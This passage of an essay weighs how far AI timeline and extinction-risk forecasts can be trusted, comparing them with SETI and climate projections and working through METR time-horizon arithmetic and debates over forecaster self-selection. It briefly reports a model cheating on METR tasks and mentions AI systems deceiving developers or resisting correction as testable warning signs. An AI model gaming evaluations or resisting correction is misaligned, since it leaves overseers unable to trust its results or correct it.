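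Some of the other seven projections failed for a reason unrelated to their physics. A climate projection combines a model of how the Earth responds to greenhouse gases with a guess about how much gas people will emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared predicted and observed warming per unit of added heating. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's central projection from 1988, for example, overestimated warming by about half, mostly because emissions of methane and some industrial gases grew less than he had assumed. Adjusting old forecasts with hindsight is arguably generous, and the 14 should not replace the 10 that were consistent without adjustment, but it isolates the part of the forecast that rests on climate science.

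Parts of climate science get less correction from observation. Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling carbon dioxide, takes centuries to appear in full. An American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 before narrowing it to between 2.5 and 4 degrees in 2021. Estimates of the harm from extreme warming vary much more. When the economist William Nordhaus surveyed a small group of experts for *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), natural scientists' estimates of the economic damage were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. That resembles the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on the risk of extinction. It is as reasonable to suspect that discipline and temperament drive the estimates of climate damage as it is for AI risk.

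### Where AI forecasting fits

AI forecasting lies between the two fields, and its position depends on the question.

| Question | What could correct a wrong answer | How long correction takes |
|---|---|---|
| Do intelligent aliens exist? | A signal; silence corrects almost nothing so far | No correction since 1960 |
| How much does the Earth warm for a given amount of greenhouse gas? | Temperature records | One or two decades for a projection |
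| What will AI score on a test, or how long a task will it complete? | New models | Months to a few years |
| When will AGI arrive? | AI's progress, and the passing of predicted dates | Years to decades |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Extinction, or survival until 2100 | Up to 74 years |

AI forecasters can check their predictions about capabilities sooner than climate scientists can check theirs, because climate scientists must wait for a trend to stand out from the weather. Forecasters also get some feedback on their timelines, as the AI Futures Project's repeated revisions show. SETI researchers have had no comparable reason to revise their estimates.

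Climate scientists can learn more about the distant future from checking their projections than AI forecasters can from checking theirs. Projections made in 1975 and projections for 2100 both depend on how much the Earth warms per unit of added heating, so fifty years of success with the first supports the second. In AI, benchmark scores measure how fast models improve, but not how much improvement AGI requires or what very capable AI would do. AI forecasting has no theory as strong as the physics that links short-range and long-range climate projections.

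AI forecasters could still copy Hausfather's method. A forecast of AI progress combines an assumption about how much computing power developers will use with an estimate of how much that computing power will improve AI. If forecasters recorded the two separately, a reader could later tell whether a forecast failed because investment rose unexpectedly or because the forecaster misunderstood how AI improves.

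Estimates of AI risk are closer to SETI, and sceptics who cite the absence of an AI catastrophe so far as strong evidence against the risk make the same mistake as people who cite the lack of a detected signal as strong evidence that we are alone. The concerned participants in the 2023 debate gave a median estimate of 20% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, three years without a catastrophe would lower it to about 19.4%. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come with much more capable systems, so quiet years beforehand should lower their estimates even less.

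The SETI analogy understates the selection problem in AI forecasting, because a forecaster's opinion of the odds is the product. If believers fill a forecasting institute, the public gets high estimates. Morrison wrote that most people who had looked into SETI thought it more useful to search as powerfully as possible than to estimate the chance of success in advance. Believers at a SETI institute would search keenly, and their opinion of the odds might influence where they point the telescope, but it would not affect whether a signal exists, and other observatories could check any signal they found.

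AI risk also differs from SETI in that evidence can arrive before the main event. An AI system might deceive its developers or resist correction long before any system could threaten humanity, and researchers can test for such behaviour now. SETI has no obvious equivalent, since even a partial signal from another civilisation would itself be the discovery. Such tests make AI risk somewhat more like climate science, but only to the extent that people agree beforehand on what a result would imply. Participants in the 2023 debate found few results that would have changed their views much.

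Forecasts about AI and the climate, unlike those about extraterrestrial intelligence, may affect the outcomes they predict because people can act on them. Hansen's 1988 projection came out too warm partly because governments restricted industrial gases that trap heat as well as destroy the ozone layer. Hausfather and colleagues could allow for this because other scientists had measured the gases in the air. If high risk estimates lead AI developers to be more careful and no catastrophe follows, nobody will have a comparable measurement of how much the care achieved, and both the forecasters and their critics will be able to say that they were right.

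## Whether the forecasts can be judged on their reasoning

The most important AI forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes in time to be useful, but readers can examine the reasoning behind them now. Defenders of the field say readers should do this, because an argument's quality does not depend on who makes it. That is true of arguments, but much of what forecasters publish is judgement, which readers have to take partly on trust.

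### Arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. People can accept Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why he became a mathematician, because others have run it through several proof-checking programs. A critic who concludes that AGI is far off because the people predicting it soon are enthusiasts commits the fallacy, since their motives have no bearing on whether they are right.

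A forecaster's opinion that AGI is coming soon is evidence for that claim only if the forecaster would be less likely to hold it if AGI were far off. Suppose that forecasters who joined the field out of enthusiasm would say "AGI soon" with 95% probability if it were coming soon, and with 85% probability if it were not. Hearing them should raise a reader's probability from 20% to only about 22%. Now suppose they also point to a fact that the reader can check, and that is three times as likely if AGI is coming soon. That fact alone should raise the reader's probability from 20% to about 43%, whatever the forecasters' reasons for joining the field.

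AI Impacts accepted this limit when it applied its selection argument only to predictions that rest on personal judgement. Almost all AGI forecasts combine argument and judgement, so it helps to examine the parts of one separately.

### A forecast anyone can recompute

METR measures the time horizon of an AI system: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the number of months until it grows from *L₀* to *L* is

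*T* = *d* × log₂(*L* / *L₀*).

Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Length of task | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 13.5 months | 23.7 months |
| One year | 28 months | 49 months |
| 100 years | 54 months | 95 months |

Anyone can redo these sums, and a forecaster's temperament can't change them. It can change the inputs.

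The starting length and the past doubling time come from measurements. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours, close to the 16 used here. Measurement has become harder since then. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June METR couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Starting from 270 hours instead of 11 moves the forecast date for a one-year task about 18 months earlier at the faster doubling rate and 32 months earlier at the slower one.

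The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's older estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers will be unable to keep expanding one kind of training so quickly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, which suggests that the slowdown had not come by then.

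Other inputs are mostly judgement. The AI Futures Project's model starts from the same kind of extrapolation, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) call the inputs that don't come from data "intuitive guesses" in *AI Futures Model*. One is how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers. Kokotajlo wondered whether month-long tasks would be enough or whether AI would have to manage tasks 100 years long. In the table, that choice moves the date by about three and a half years at the faster rate and six at the slower one. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to about an hour, which adds 15 months to every wait at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one.

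Forecasters also disagree about whether the length of task AI can do will keep doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the doublings to get quicker because they think AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If the first doubling took seven months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, AI could do a one-year task in 36 months instead of 49, and tasks of every length within 70 months. Keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs but assuming a constant doubling time moves the forecast for the full automation of coding about five years later, to 2034.

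An enthusiast can therefore pick short tasks and a steepening curve, and a doubter can pick the opposite. But even the doubter's choice of 100-year tasks and seven-month doublings gives a wait of only eight years. Someone who expects AGI after 2060 has to reject the model altogether, perhaps by denying that the trend will last or that software tasks can stand in for other work. There are decent grounds for both objections. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, and a one-year task is 250 times as long as an eight-hour one. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series begins with a model from 2019, so by that rule it would probably continue for about seven more years.

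The most important judgement, whether to trust the model at all, comes before any calculation. Kokotajlo writes that a model like this is only appropriate for someone who has already concluded that AGI is a serious possibility. Critics suspect that forecasters reached that conclusion before they entered the field.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much the choice of model can matter. It takes a model Epoch published in 2023 to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and uses forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament for some of the inputs. The model gives a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' numbers and 65% with the experts'. When the tournament's organisers asked the participants directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%. The experts' odds were about five times the superforecasters' in the direct answers but only 1.6 times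 in the model's results, so the two groups disagreed much less about the inputs than about the conclusion. Either the superforecasters had not worked out what their own beliefs implied, or they had good reasons to distrust models of this kind, and we can't tell which from the numbers. Some of the gap may also come from differing definitions of transformative AI.

### Early dates and wide ranges

At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates were early, but its ranges were wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He also gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, a phrase too vague to score.

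Newspapers tended to overlook the wide range of dates in the forecasts. The AI Futures Project complained that several had presented it as confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, which was close to the single year it considered most likely (the mode). When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes well before the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Some articles compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

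Both forecasters leaned against their own inclinations when setting their ranges. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, and he moved both later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt that AI would progress faster than the model indicated, but mostly went with the model. He also mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines, but readers cannot check it. Wide ranges are hard to test, since a coding forecast that runs from 2027 to 2085 will be compatible with almost anything that happens.

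The group's corrections to its earlier model are less reassuring. With Lifland's median inputs and quickening doublings, the model published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, while the December model forecast one in December 2031. Four changes explain the difference: revised inputs, a smaller boost from AI-assisted research, slower growth in computing power and staff, and an allowance for the computing power that experiments need. Each moved the forecast one or two years later. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, four corrections would all point the same way only one time in eight. People who expect AGI soon may look less hard for mistakes that make it seem closer. However, part of the shift came from new data, so not all of the changes were corrections of mistakes.

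The better-reasoned model may still turn out to be less accurate than the flawed one it replaced. By November 2026 the group thought a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

During 2026 the group added a method that relies less on task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift is now 2, that it must reach 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. The wait is therefore 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months. The endpoint is clearer than with task length, but the starting value is less certain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4. Starting at 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months, and starting at 4 gives 13. METR thought self-selection had made its figures too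 low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study.

Kokotajlo was struck that task length, uplift and company revenue all gave nearly the same date "independently", but the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland looked at one set of results first.

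### The arguments nobody develops

Readers can't reliably judge forecasts by checking the arguments if the best arguments on one side were never written. Nuño Sempere raised this worry in an essay about high risk estimates, quoting a discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group. One member observed that Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists probably all sincerely feel that they have answered every common objection and that their opponents haven't heard the answers. Christianity has many more full-time apologists than full-time critics of apologetics, so a fair-minded reader who weighs the published arguments will find that they favor Christianity, whether or not it is true.

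Unconvinced experts do little to correct this bias. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will probably work on something else. The Samotsvety discussion mentions neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will be enough, engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect AI to be safe by default. If pressed, they would probably give weak reasons that AI safety specialists could easily answer, though their case might be much stronger after years of work. Sceptics who leave early are therefore missing from the count of opinions, as in Trammell's model, and their arguments are missing too.

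At least one sceptic had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the code behind its timeline only because the scenario kept spreading. Less famous forecasts presumably don't get this kind of inspection.

The Samotsvety members didn't claim that the winning side of a tilted debate must be wrong. Opponents of creationism also built up a large stock of ready answers, and they were right. One member suggested looking at whether better-informed people tend to move to one side. Sempere, who thinks the selection argument is powerful, still put the chance of doom at around 10%.

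### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Sempere. He thought that effective altruists look harder for flaws in their own arguments than apologists do, and that people had been arguing about AI risk for long enough to find most of the arguments. He wrote that one side putting in ten times as much effort would matter much less when people were looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

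Whether Bensinger is right depends on how quickly arguments get weaker. Suppose each side finds its strongest arguments first, and the *n*th adds 1/*n* to the log-odds. A side with ten arguments then leads a side with one by about 1.9, and a side with 1,000 leads a side with 100 by about 2.3, which multiplies the odds by about ten. If the *n*th argument adds only 1/*n*², the lead is 0.55 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second. His reply therefore works only if late arguments together add almost nothing.

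The debate is also newer than it looks. Sempere points out that many early arguments about AI risk were about systems very different from today's neural networks, and Bensinger agrees that MIRI hadn't expected the methods that succeeded. The detailed case for short timelines is newer still. The AI Futures Project built its 2025 model without realising that it relied on the assumption that improvements in AI software would not get harder to find. Whether they get harder to find is not an obscure question, so in 2025 people had evidently not yet found all the important objections.

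Bensinger also argued that readers can inspect the arguments for themselves, so selection usually adds only a few minutes of searching. This is a good answer to the worry about finding arguments, but readers must still judge how much each one counts. Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, observes that people usually agree which way a consideration points and disagree about its weight. People generally accept that longer time horizons are evidence for AGI, for example, but a reader can't learn how strong that evidence is from a search engine. Inspection can also be slow. Sempere needed some time to understand Aquinas's proofs of God's existence and see why they failed.

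Bensinger's most persuasive evidence is MIRI's history. Its founders wanted to bring about AGI as quickly as possible, but a few years later Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that AGI was dangerous. The investor Peter Thiel, its first big donor, had liked its optimism and stopped supporting it once he found it too gloomy. So Yudkowsky changed his mind against his organisation's financial interest, which is hard to explain by self-selection. But this evidence concerns MIRI's early years, and people who joined later knew it was pessimistic.

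Sempere replied that nobody is paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger thought the larger imbalance was in the opposite direction, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber AI safety specialists and have an interest in arguing that their work is safe. The sceptical side has also become better organised since their exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued in detail that AI is a normal technology, and in November 2025 the AI Futures Project's newsletter published an essay on what that view shares with *AI 2027*.

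### Deferring to a self-selected group

Most readers will never check a model or read both sides of this debate, so they have to decide whose judgement to trust. Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, thinks people should almost always adopt the consensus of the best-informed group and give their own opinion no more weight than any equally capable person's. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider should say 60%, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too, since neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to be wrong.

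Averaging more people's guesses helps because their errors partly cancel. In Lewis's example, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. But self-selection adds an error that forecasters share, which doesn't cancel. In the threshold model, the forecasters' log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.6, and if temperament accounted for half the variance in beliefs, their average was about 1.35 too high. A single forecaster's typical error is then √(1.35² + 0.6²), or 1.48, and averaging 100 forecasters reduces it only to about 1.35.

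Lewis allows for this by correcting the views of a group with a known bias before averaging. He gives theism a probability of about 10%, after mostly discounting the views of philosophers of religion because of how they came to their subject. But he does not think specialists always deserve such a discount. In the early 1940s, the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that someone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would generally have denied this, and the physicists were right.

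AI forecasters might resemble either group. Lewis suggests checking whether experts who talk to a rival group adopt its view, and which group convinces a third party with access to both. On timelines, this favours the AI specialists, since the superforecasters began with lower expectations and had caught up with the specialists by 2026. On risk, neither side in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate adopted the other's view.

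Discounting a group also doesn't justify relying on one's own hunches. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Someone who distrusts AI specialists should look for another group with a good record, such as superforecasters, though they also underestimated recent progress in AI. Lewis's question also applies to the AI Futures Project, which declines to defer to AI researchers because they disagree and mostly haven't thought deeply about forecasting AGI. That is a fair reason, but a group that defers to nobody needs a good record of its own.

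Deference can also distort a consensus. Suppose Adam's probability is 80% and Beatrice and Charlie each start at 40%, for an average of 53%. If Beatrice and Charlie both move to 60% out of respect for Adam, and he doesn't move, the average of their published opinions is 67%. To avoid this, Lewis recommends that people publish their own reading of the evidence separately from the view they hold after deferring. Lifland partly does this by publishing the model's output beside his adjusted forecast, but the inputs to the group's models already include some deference to colleagues.

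Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. After the 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. A reader who splits the difference, as Lewis's outsider does, gets about 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1.7%. Lewis acknowledges that simple averaging is not quite the right rule, and here the choice of rule changes the answer about sixfold.
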